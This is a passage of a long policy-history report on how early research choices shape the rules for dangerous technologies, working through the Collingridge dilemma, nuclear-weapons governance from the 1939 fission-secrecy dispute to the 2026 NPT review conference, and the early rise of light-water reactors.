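# How early research decisions shape the rules for dangerous technologies, and when those rules settle

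## The question, the terms and how the cases are dated

Governments use laws, treaties and inspection bodies to try to contain technologies that can serve as weapons or could cause a catastrophe by accident. A technology's regime consists of these instruments and the practices that people in the field accept. By the time a legislature or diplomatic conference takes up the subject, researchers and their funders have usually already chosen what to study, build, publish, share or avoid. An early research decision is a choice of this kind made before binding rules exist. Some of these decisions are written into law years later.

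The time between a discovery and binding rules varies a great deal. In the United States, binding funding rules for recombinant DNA (DNA that joins pieces from different organisms) came within about three years of the first experiments. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, came almost thirty years after chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission. The comparison is a little unfair, because one is a single country's conditions on research money and the other is a treaty for the whole world, and the United States had a domestic atomic energy law by 1946. The questions here are which early decisions entered the later rules, when those rules settled, and why they settled then. The evidence comes from eight cases: nuclear weapons, civil reactors, chemical and biological weapons, recombinant DNA, public cryptography, research on enhanced pathogens and mirror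 life, autonomous weapons, and frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### Missing knowledge and missing power

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the best-known form of the timing problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change its course, but they cannot know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

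Collingridge's dilemma is that people know too little about a technology early on to control it well, and later lack the power to change it because firms, users and officials have arranged their affairs around it and will resist. Genus and Stirling found that writers on responsible innovation often cite Collingridge, but mostly on the lack of knowledge.

The problems of knowledge and control are worth separating because real cases combine them in different ways. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, uses the distinction to sort several decades of experience. It defines knowledge as knowing what the risks are, which activities drive them and by what mechanism, and control as technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. The risks of car exhaust were fairly easy to understand because the chemistry of combustion stayed the same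 as engines changed, so regulators could work out what to limit. The risks of civil aviation were hard to understand but easy to control. Nobody can fully predict rare failures in a complex system, but a modest number of competent organisations run standardised aircraft, and no one campaigns against strict safety. The risks of chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant and aerosol gases that deplete the ozone layer, were hard both to understand and to control. Chemists identified the mechanism only in the 1970s, when the products were already in wide use and had an industry behind them.

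In this sorting, scientific research, including recombinant DNA work, ranks lowest on knowledge and among the highest on control, because public agencies fund much of it and can attach conditions to the money. That goes against the popular reading of Collingridge, which holds that trying to control technology is futile. The article limits its claim, though, because good management or luck may explain why a feared catastrophe did not happen.

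Collingridge also thought societies could still influence technology, and he advised them to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to discover and reverse. He saw long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure as warning signs that a technology would be hard to correct.

In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) observe that Collingridge thought the scientific side of innovation was much easier to control than the market side. If he was right, decisions in the laboratory deserve more attention than they usually get. Liebert and Schmidt also note that he was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. This makes his dilemma difficult to test against history, so the cases need their own dating method.

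### The speed of law

The pacing problem is a different complaint, which Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, set out in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). He argued that technologies develop at an accelerating pace while the legal means of overseeing them are, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures deadlock, agencies struggle to issue or revise regulations, and courts take years. As a result, in his account, obsolete frameworks govern some problems and others get no meaningful oversight.

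In the introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), Andrew Askland compares a regulation to a snapshot of a technology that is already moving out of the frame. The European Union's AI Act is a recent example of this lag. According to Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023), the European Commission's 2021 proposal addressed systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. Legislators were still fighting over the omission in the final weeks of negotiation in 2023.

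The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma are different, though people often treat them as the same. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, uses "pacing" as another name for the issue of timing that Collingridge described. A parliament that could pass any statute overnight would have no pacing problem but would still face Collingridge's dilemma in a technology's first years, because nobody would know yet what to forbid.

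A rule can also stay in place for decades after lawmakers have the knowledge and legal authority to change it, because they are slow to act. In 1958 the United States Congress adopted the Delaney Clause, which banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon had reason to think that at least half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts ruled that only Congress could change the clause, and Congress did not narrow it until 1996.

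Expiry dates in statutes, faster rulemaking and wider powers for an agency to update a list help governments act faster. They do little for a government that does not yet know what the harm is, or that knows but cannot overcome resistance from the industry causing it. Some people also defend slow lawmaking. Warren Burger, later Chief Justice of the United States, wrote in 1967 that it was not the law's role to keep fully in pace with science. A premature rule can also lock in an inferior design.

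All this limits what an interval can show. Twenty years between an invention and a law might reflect a gridlocked parliament, honest ignorance, or a powerful opponent, and we cannot tell which from the number alone.

### Lock-in and soft law

Lock-in occurs when equipment, skills, interests and rules have grown around one choice, making it hard to abandon. A country that relies on petrol cars, for example, has filling stations, refineries, trained mechanics, fuel taxes and suburbs designed for households with cars. A better engine has to compete with that whole system.

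Lock-in can reinforce itself. Genus and Stirling retell an example from electricity supply that Collingridge called the hedging circle. Planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they forecast generous growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more. The forecast comes true, and spending on efficiency or smaller plants still looks like the risky option.

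The idea of lock-in fits large power stations well. Technologies such as a published algorithm or a DNA sequence don't require large physical structures, so any lock-in has to come from skills, habits, commercial interests and the rules themselves. Rabitz (2025) focuses on the rules in *A theory of international technology regulation*. He argues that when states tighten the international rules for a technology, they add a layer to the guidelines they first adopted, so the rules harden over time but their substance changes little.

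Those first guidelines are usually soft law, a term for guidelines, codes and commitments that set expectations but that no court will enforce. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021), Marchant gives the example of stem cell research, where scientists who want to publish in a leading journal must show that they followed the field's agreed standards. No statute requires this, but few researchers can ignore the journals.

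Most soft law is weaker than that. Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. But even a weak code can gain force later. Once an industry has accepted a principle, a court may hold a company liable for harm caused by ignoring it, and an insurer may refuse to cover a company that does not comply.

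### Three dates for each case

The start date is the first public demonstration that the technology, or its key step, works. A theoretical prediction is too early, because many predictions lead nowhere. Commercial sale is too late, because most of the research decisions have been made by then. The demonstration has to be public because people outside the laboratory can hardly argue over rules for work they don't know about. The start date for a secret programme is therefore later than its first success.

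In this report, the first binding rule is the first law, treaty or funding condition that someone can enforce against the people doing the research. Funding conditions count because an agency can stop the money, although a privately funded laboratory may be free to ignore them. Journal policies, such as those for stem cell research, do not count because an editor can refuse a paper but cannot control the experiment. Another author might reasonably define "binding" differently. National rules and treaties also need separate dates. Otherwise, the comparison would be unfair in the same way as the one between recombinant DNA and nuclear weapons.

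This report uses its own definition of a regime's settlement date, which is the date after which changes amend the regime's categories and institutions but no longer replace them. Suppose a law requires a licence for any machine above a certain power, and an agency issues the licences. If the legislature later raises the power limit or doubles the agency's staff, the regime was already settled, because these changes only amend it. The regime had not settled if the legislature instead abolishes the licence and regulates what people do with the machines.

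We can apply this test with confidence only in hindsight, so any settlement date for a young regime is provisional. Even an old settlement may not last. Rabitz describes two scholarly views of entrenched systems. In one, resistance to change builds up gradually. In the other, a system stays in place until a strong enough shock displaces it, and such a shock could undo a settlement that had held for decades. A settled regime may also be a bad one. Rabitz uses the term "historical inefficiency" for cases where past events keep in place rules that are worse than the available alternatives.

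The choice of start date needs particular scrutiny because it can reverse a comparison. In a hypothetical example, technology A gets its first binding rule in 1980 and technology B in 1985.

| Event that starts the clock | Technology A | Years to A's first binding rule | Technology B | Years to B's first binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical prediction | 1950 | 30 | 1965 | 20 |
| First public demonstration | 1960 | 20 | 1970 | 15 |
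| First product on sale | 1975 | 5 | 1972 | 13 |

Lawmakers dealt with B faster than A if we count from the demonstration, but much more slowly if we count from the first sale. The starting point also matters in the nuclear case. The wait for the Non-Proliferation Treaty was almost thirty years from the discovery of fission, but about twenty-three from the first nuclear explosion in 1945. Differences of a few years between cases therefore mean little, and a large difference means something only if it remains under another reasonable choice of start.

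### Three routes from a research decision to a rule

An early research decision can shape later law by creating or removing a chokepoint, which is a scarce material, machine or skill that a technology needs and that authorities can watch or withhold. Particle physics, which is not one of the eight cases, offers an example. Some physicists worried that heavy-ion collisions in new accelerators might set off a catastrophic process. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts this among the risks with strong conditions for control, because the accelerators stood at two large laboratories, Brookhaven on Long Island and CERN near Geneva, and the researchers formed a small, closely connected community. Experts could review the risk before the experiments went ahead. If the same experiment had been possible on a bench with common parts, nobody would have known whom to review. Publishing a cheap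 method can remove a chokepoint in this way, and lawmakers cannot easily restore it later.

Researchers may also supply the categories that the law copies. Legislators need a definition, a threshold or a list, and experts in the field often already have one. Robert Kehoe was the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, and his findings came to determine the official limit for safe exposure. Genus and Stirling consider that limit an error and blame the dominance of a field by a few experts. Borrowed categories can also fail when a label covers too many different things or isn't updated as the research changes. Legislative bans on cloning and stem cell research had this weakness, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, and scientists readily worked around them. Showing that researchers shaped a given law in this way requires more than a shared word. The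 category must have come from the researchers first, and lawmakers must have had another way to draw the line.

Finally, a decision to build a new technology can give its investors, employees, customers and scientists a reason to keep it. Collingridge thought that experts tended to be too optimistic about the technologies they worked on and to serve the large organisations that commissioned their advice. These groups do not always prevail. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before governments began to clean them up, and carmakers had reason to resist, but the case for regulation became easier to make as traffic grew and engineers demonstrated better pollution controls.

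An entrenched interest can also delay the first binding rule for years and yet hasten settlement. Once there is a rule it finds acceptable, it has good reason to protect that rule from replacement.

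## Nuclear weapons, from the 1939 dispute over publication to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found that a uranium atom can split when a neutron strikes it, a process physicists named fission. One fission releases little energy by everyday standards, but it also releases two or three neutrons that can split more atoms. If on average more than one of them does, the number of fissions grows with each step of this chain reaction. Reactor operators hold the reaction at a steady rate, while in a bomb it grows uncontrolled in a fraction of a second. Natural uranium will not explode, so a bomb needs either uranium with a much larger share of the rare form uranium-235, or plutonium, an element that forms in reactors. Most of the rules that governments later wrote concern these two materials and the plants that make them.

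### Szilard's request and the French refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for Britain, thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, when nobody knew of an element that would sustain one. He feared from the start that it could lead to a weapon. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed what he did next from physicists' letters and later interviews. Szilard took out a patent, then the only way a scientist could restrict the use of an idea, and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. His British colleagues were unenthusiastic. They thought the chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind, and suspected that he wanted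 money from the patent.

News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi doubted that a chain reaction would happen and thought it prudent to play the possibility down, whereas Szilard thought it prudent to assume the worst. In early February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that bombs might follow and that physicists might have to hold back results, and he promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy, and weeks passed without a cable from Szilard.

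In March Joliot-Curie's team reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found this independently and had sent papers to the *Physical Review*, but had then asked the editor to delay them. Szilard argued that there was still something to protect, because nobody had published the number of neutrons that each fission releases. On 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a worked-out scheme. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to prove who was first, and the editors would hold them back. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr went along too, although he doubted that the bomb was feasible or that the secret would keep. Joliot-Curie's final answer came in early April: "my opinion is to publish now". On 22 April *Nature*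 printed his team's estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. (The true figure is about 2.5.)

In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the United States government's account of August 1945, Smyth attributed the French refusal to one letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart found several reasons. The French had probably read a news release that wrongly credited a Washington laboratory with their discovery. They needed to be first if they were to raise money for industrial nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb. Joliot-Curie also believed in open science. And as far as the French knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting the pact, so they did not expect every laboratory to keep it.

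The April paper had quick effects. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists wrote to the War Office.

Weart thinks that Szilard came very close to success, but that seems generous. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another once they had heard of fission. Measuring the neutrons was harder, and only the Paris and Columbia groups were attempting it at the time. Secrecy might have delayed other groups by some months, but physicists elsewhere already knew what to look for.

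### Self-censorship in 1940 and the German graphite question

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States continued. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to arrange secrecy, and proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers. The only response he got was an admiral's suggestion in April 1940 that the physicists censor themselves.

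In February Szilard had already sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that a reactor had a good chance of working, with a request not to print it. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting that reactors would make a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. In June the journal printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step towards that element without seeing its connection to fission. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who sat on a National Research Council committee, wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission before publication. (Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April, Weart to about the start of June.) Within a few weeks a group of physicists was reading all American work on the subject and holding back whatever looked sensitive, without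 government involvement.

The secrecy had mixed results. German physicists worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb in July 1940 without Turner's paper, according to Ord. Soviet physicists learned of it only from spies, in 1943. But in 1940 they noticed that prominent names were disappearing from American journals, and inferred that the United States was working on a bomb.

The claim that the physicists' silence may have affected the war rests on graphite. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The candidates were graphite (a form of carbon) and heavy water (a rare form of water). In April 1940 Fermi and a student measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and got a very low figure, which meant that graphite might work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish. Fermi lost his temper, but the senior physicist at Columbia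 took Szilard's side and the figure stayed secret. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg tested German graphite, got a much higher figure and concluded that it was unsuitable. The German project turned to heavy water from Norway, but Allied bombing and sabotage kept interrupting the supply.

Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor experiments, also treats Bothe's result as an error that made the German project depend on Norway.

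Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject that account. They translated German wartime reports and recalculated both sides' measurements with modern data. Bothe's graphite contained more boron, a strong absorber of neutrons, than any graphite in Fermi's experiments. His conclusion was therefore right for the graphite he could get, although it was wrong for carbon itself. American firms made their graphite from petroleum coke, a by-product of oil refining, and in the winter of 1941–42 the American physicists learned of a very pure supply in Pennsylvania. Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steelworks were short of all kinds of coke.

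Park and colleagues do not discuss American secrecy, but their chronology weakens the case that it mattered. The Germans would have learned from Fermi's figure that impurities, rather than carbon itself, were absorbing Bothe's neutrons. But Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen reported boron in the same graphite in April 1941. The German Army's reviewers knew about the boron when they assessed the project in February 1942, and they still rejected graphite because they thought it practically impossible to make carbon any purer. So knowing the main thing they could have learned from Fermi's paper did not change their decision. The Germans might also have overlooked the paper if it had been published. Soviet physicists published graphite's properties as a moderator in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and Ord finds no sign that the countries that needed the result noticed it.

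An American paper by a Nobel laureate in 1940 might have sent Bothe looking for boron months earlier, but it would not have given Germany the coke. Katja Grace, who studied Szilard's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2015, came to a similar view. According to the summary of her findings in MIRI's *New report*, Szilard probably slowed the German project somewhat, but this may have made little difference because the project was far behind for unrelated reasons.

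### The 1946 plan for international ownership

By the end of 1945 the bomb was public knowledge, and scientists had formed groups to press for international control of atomic energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the plans that came out of this movement. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The American secretary of state then appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The committee's consultants, led by Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946.

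The consultants decided that the simplest plan, a treaty that banned bombs and relied on inspectors alone to check, would fail. Nuclear power and bombs require much of the same work, from mining uranium to producing fissionable material, so an inspector at a national plant would have to judge the owner's intentions. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the engineers they watched, and the consultants doubted that able people would spend their careers on police work. Governments would still compete to build the plants, each worried that another was getting ahead.

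They proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, including uranium mines, plants that separate uranium-235 and reactors that make plutonium. Countries could carry on other activities, such as medical research, under licence. The authority's scientists would do the most advanced work so that they could recognise violations.

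The plan began with uranium because, as far as anyone knew, there was no way to make a bomb without it. If the authority alone could lawfully mine uranium, any national mine would be a violation, and inspectors would not need to work out what the government intended it for. The consultants also wanted the authority to spread its plants among countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would then gain no great lead, and the others would have warning long before it could build a useful number of bombs.

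Here researchers supplied the categories for a proposed law, one of the routes from research to rules described in the previous section. People who had built the bomb drew the distinction between dangerous and safe work, while the diplomats could have chosen the obvious alternative of a plain ban on weapons. The plan also made sense only because the physics of fission had been published in 1939. Nobody could base control on keeping the idea secret, so the consultants based it on the material.

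### Baruch, Gromyko and the end of the American monopoly

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American position. The plan Baruch presented in June 1946 kept the international authority but gave it less control over the mines. It also added automatic punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working.

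A few days later, Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union with a proposal that reversed the order. Governments would first ban the weapons and destroy existing stocks, then discuss controls. Soviet leaders had practical reasons to refuse Baruch's terms. They would have had to admit a foreign authority to their mines and industry while the Americans still had the bomb, and give up the veto in a United Nations where the Americans could usually find a majority. Stalin also had his own bomb project, which he had expanded after Hiroshima.

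Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes, though many people have blamed Baruch's changes, particularly the clause on the veto. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had in the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. Still, it is hard to see how Acheson and Lilienthal's original version would have succeeded, because it too required Stalin to open the Soviet Union to foreign managers before the American bombs were gone.

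Congress narrowed the room for agreement further with the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, seven weeks after Baruch's speech. The Act made a civilian commission the owner of the country's fissionable material. It also created a legal category, restricted data, which covered information about nuclear weapons and fissionable material even when a private scientist had produced it. Officials could not share information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. This ended the wartime partnership with Britain, which tested its own bomb in 1952. The Army's wartime secrecy, which came between Breit's committee and the Act, would have given Congress a model for restricted data even without the physicists' help.

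In 1946 the United States offered, on conditions, to give up a weapon that no other country had. The Soviet test of August 1949 removed the basis for that offer. Any agreement now had to disarm two rivals at once, and each year of production made it harder for inspectors to establish how much either had made and hidden.

### From Atoms for Peace to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a smaller plan in a speech to the United Nations that became known as Atoms for Peace. Governments would contribute some of their fissionable material to an international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, farming and electric power. The following year, Congress loosened the 1946 Act so that American firms could build reactors and sell them abroad. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. It never became the bank of nuclear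 material that Eisenhower had described, but its statute allowed it to carry out inspections.

The IAEA's inspections, called safeguards, at first covered only particular items, such as a reactor that one country had sold to another on condition that it stayed in peaceful use. The buyer could build a second reactor and keep inspectors out of it. So the agency was doing more or less what Oppenheimer's group had rejected, inspecting plants that national governments owned, and it inspected only some of them. Governments accepted this because the requirements were light and because inspection was a condition of buying nuclear equipment.

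By 1964 five countries had tested a bomb: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. American and Soviet diplomats had failed to reach an agreement in 1946, but both countries now wanted to keep the number from growing, and Soviet leaders were especially anxious about West Germany. In August 1967 the two countries submitted identical drafts of a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970.

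The treaty divides its members into two classes. A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries had done so, and a country that first tested later cannot join them in that class. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return, it has a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

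In 1971 the IAEA's board approved a model for the safeguards that the treaty required. These became known as comprehensive safeguards because they apply to all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, whoever supplied it. The government keeps accounts of the material, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. They aim to notice missing material early enough for other governments to act.

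India, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, set off a nuclear explosion in May 1974 and called it peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied on a promise of peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1978 they published common guidelines on what they would sell and on what conditions. The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government applies them through its own export laws.

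Iraq exposed a different gap in safeguards. It belonged to the treaty and had comprehensive safeguards, with inspectors visiting its declared sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that it had also been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. They had learned little about undeclared material and plants by checking Iraq's accounts. In response, the IAEA's board approved a model text, the Additional Protocol, in May 1997. Countries can choose whether to adopt it. Those that do must give the agency much more information, for example about uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment, and inspectors can ask to visit places where the government has declared no nuclear material.

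Oppenheimer's consultants had predicted this weakness, saying that inspectors would struggle to police plants under national control. The fixes gave inspectors more to examine but left the plants under that control.

### Ore and centrifuges as chokepoints

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a technology with a chokepoint. Ord's study contains two facts that put this to the test.

The United States and Britain bought up uranium during the war and controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore by its end. This hampered the Soviet Union, which was short of uranium. The head of the Soviet project said that stocks captured in Germany brought its first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. But low-grade ore is so plentiful that Ord thinks nobody could have kept control in the long run, and the Soviet test came four years after the war. The purchases also harmed diplomacy. A spy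 had probably told Moscow about them by February 1945, which gave Stalin evidence that his allies were working against him before the talks on control began.

Plentiful ore weakens a policy of withholding uranium more than a policy of monitoring it. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have made any government-run uranium mine illegal, however common the ore, although an authority would have found it harder to monitor many possible deposits.

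Separating uranium-235 was the most expensive part of the wartime project. In Ord's breakdown, about 60% of the entire budget went to Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that housed the separation plants. American, British and Soviet teams all tried centrifuges but dropped them when they ran into practical problems. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made centrifuges work with what Ord calls relatively minor innovations, and the machines proved about 50 times more efficient than the other methods.

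The centrifuge changed what inspectors could expect to see. Officials who remembered Oak Ridge could reasonably think that separating uranium took a great power and enormous buildings. Because wartime engineers had chosen to pursue other methods, uranium separation looked like a more lasting barrier to building a bomb than it was. In 1960 the American, West German and Dutch governments agreed to keep centrifuge work secret, but in the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan and later sold them to other governments.

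A weaker version of the chokepoint claim still holds. A bomb requires uranium-235 or plutonium, which a government has to get from somewhere, so it makes sense to count the material. But the difficult step has changed several times as engineers learned more, and rules written for one version of it have had to be revised. The suppliers' lists and the Additional Protocol both shifted attention towards equipment and undeclared work, where the controls of the 1950s and 1960s were weakest.

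### A settlement date of 1970

The case could reasonably start in 1939 or 1945. Scientists in several countries had publicly confirmed fission, the key step, by the end of January 1939. The first public demonstration of the weapon was at Hiroshima in August 1945. This report uses 1939 as the start date and keeps 1945 as the alternative.

The best date for when the rules settled is 1970, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. The treaty's division between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states has not changed since then, nor has the IAEA's role as inspector. The Nuclear Suppliers Group operates alongside the treaty, and the Additional Protocol adds to the safeguards agreements without replacing them. This pattern fits Rabitz's account of rules that harden in layers.

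The rules arguably settled with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which replaced the categories under which the IAEA worked. Safeguards had previously applied to the particular items sold, but under the treaty they covered whole countries, and which countries they covered depended on the treaty's division of states into two classes. A case can also be made for 1957, when the IAEA was founded, because the agency has outlasted every later change.

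Under the definition used here, the rules settled in 1970, because the 1995 decision to extend the treaty kept all the categories and institutions. The strongest alternative date is 1995 itself. The treaty's drafters gave it an initial life of 25 years, after which the members had to decide whether and for how long to continue it. France and China joined only in 1992, and until the members extended the treaty indefinitely in May 1995, a government could plausibly treat it as an experiment. Anyone who thinks a regime with an expiry date cannot be settled has good reason to prefer 1995.

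| Event | Year | Years from fission (1939) | Years from Hiroshima (1945) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First binding national rule: US Atomic Energy Act | 1946 | 7 | 1 |
| IAEA begins work | 1957 | 18 | 12 |
| Settlement: Non-Proliferation Treaty in force | 1970 | 31 | 25 |
| Rival settlement date: treaty extended without limit | 1995 | 56 | 50 |

The table leaves out narrower treaties, such as the 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which was binding but did not regulate who could have a bomb.

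The long delay before the Non-Proliferation Treaty was, in Collingridge's terms, mostly a failure of control rather than of knowledge. Governments knew what the weapon did by August 1945 and had a detailed plan for controlling it seven months later, but the United States and the Soviet Union, whose consent mattered most, had not agreed on one. They reached agreement in the late 1960s, once both had large arsenals that the treaty let them keep and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. By then an inspection agency had existed for ten years and could take on the work.

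### The treaty in late 2026

Members review the treaty roughly every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus. The 2026 conference in New York ended on 22 May without one, after four weeks of talks. It was the third failure in a row, following 2015 and 2022. Members last agreed on a text in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

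Accounts differ slightly on why the 11th NPT Review Conference failed. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran and compares it with the two earlier failures, each of which he also attributes to a single regional issue. Jiji Press points to differences over disarmament. The drafts give some support to both explanations. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), negotiators had already removed a reference to Iran's non-compliance, all mention of North Korea's programme, and a direct call for the United States and Russia to begin talks on a successor to New START. They were still disputing a sentence that Iran must never develop nuclear weapons on the last day. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found that members were still divided over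 disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses six months after the conference.

Limits on American and Russian nuclear arsenals have never settled the way the non-proliferation rules have. Since the 1970s the two countries have negotiated a series of agreements, and each has lapsed, been replaced or lost a party. The last remaining treaty, New START, expired in February 2026. The two countries held about 90% of the world's 12,241 nuclear warheads in January 2025, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count cited by Geo News.

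The failed conference did not change the treaty, which remains in force whether or not its members can agree on a document. Experts told Geo News that it continues with less legitimacy. It has survived more serious setbacks, including North Korea's announcement in 2003 that it was leaving. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. A newer treaty, in force since 2021, bans nuclear weapons for all its members, which removes the distinction between nuclear and non-nuclear members, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. If several non-nuclear members left the 1970 treaty to build weapons, the date given here for when the rules settled would need to be reconsidered.

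## Civil nuclear reactors and the safety rules written for one design

Nuclear power stations get their heat from fission, and nearly all use it to make steam that turns a turbine. Designs differ in the fuel, the moderator that slows the neutrons, and the coolant that carries heat out of the reactor core. By the mid-1950s engineers had built or sketched reactors with many combinations of the three. Within about fifteen years most utilities were buying one type, the light-water reactor, and American regulators were basing their detailed safety rules on it.

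### Four kinds of reactor

A light-water reactor uses ordinary water as both coolant and moderator. The water absorbs some neutrons, so the reactor needs enriched uranium, which has a larger share of uranium-235 than natural uranium. A pressurised-water reactor keeps the water liquid at around 300°C by holding it at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. In a boiling-water reactor, the water turns to steam in the core.

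Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive. If a large pipe broke in a light-water reactor, much of the cooling water would flash into steam and escape, and the fuel could melt unless emergency pumps replaced the water. Some other designs are instead cooled by sodium, which stays liquid at reactor temperatures without high pressure. Others use helium to cool a large graphite core that heats up slowly.

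| Type | Coolant | Moderator | Usual fuel | A main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water | The same water | Enriched uranium | Hot water under pressure can escape quickly |
| Heavy water (Canada's Candu) | Heavy water | Heavy water | Natural uranium | Heavy water is expensive, and the coolant is also under pressure |
| Gas-cooled | Carbon dioxide or helium | Graphite | Natural or enriched uranium | Gas carries heat poorly, so the core is large |
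| Sodium-cooled | Liquid sodium | None | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water |

### From submarines to Shippingport

Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) attributes the dominance of light-water reactors largely to the United States Navy. After the Second World War, the Navy wanted a submarine that could stay under water without needing air for a diesel engine. Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran the nuclear project, chose a pressurised-water reactor, which was compact. According to Cowan, he decided before all the studies of the alternatives were complete. The *Nautilus*, which used this design, went to sea in January 1955. The Navy also tried a sodium-cooled reactor in a second submarine, the *Seawolf*, but soon replaced it with a pressurised-water one.

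The first full-scale civil plant in the United States, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, came out of the same programme. When Rickover's project to build a reactor for an aircraft carrier was in danger, he offered the civil plant as a fallback that would produce useful information for a later carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body Congress created in 1946, wanted more research first but lost the argument. Shippingport began supplying electricity in December 1957.

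The choice suited the country because its enrichment plants, built for bombs, could supply the fuel. Britain and France had less enrichment capacity and began with reactors that used natural uranium and graphite, and Canada developed heavy-water reactors.

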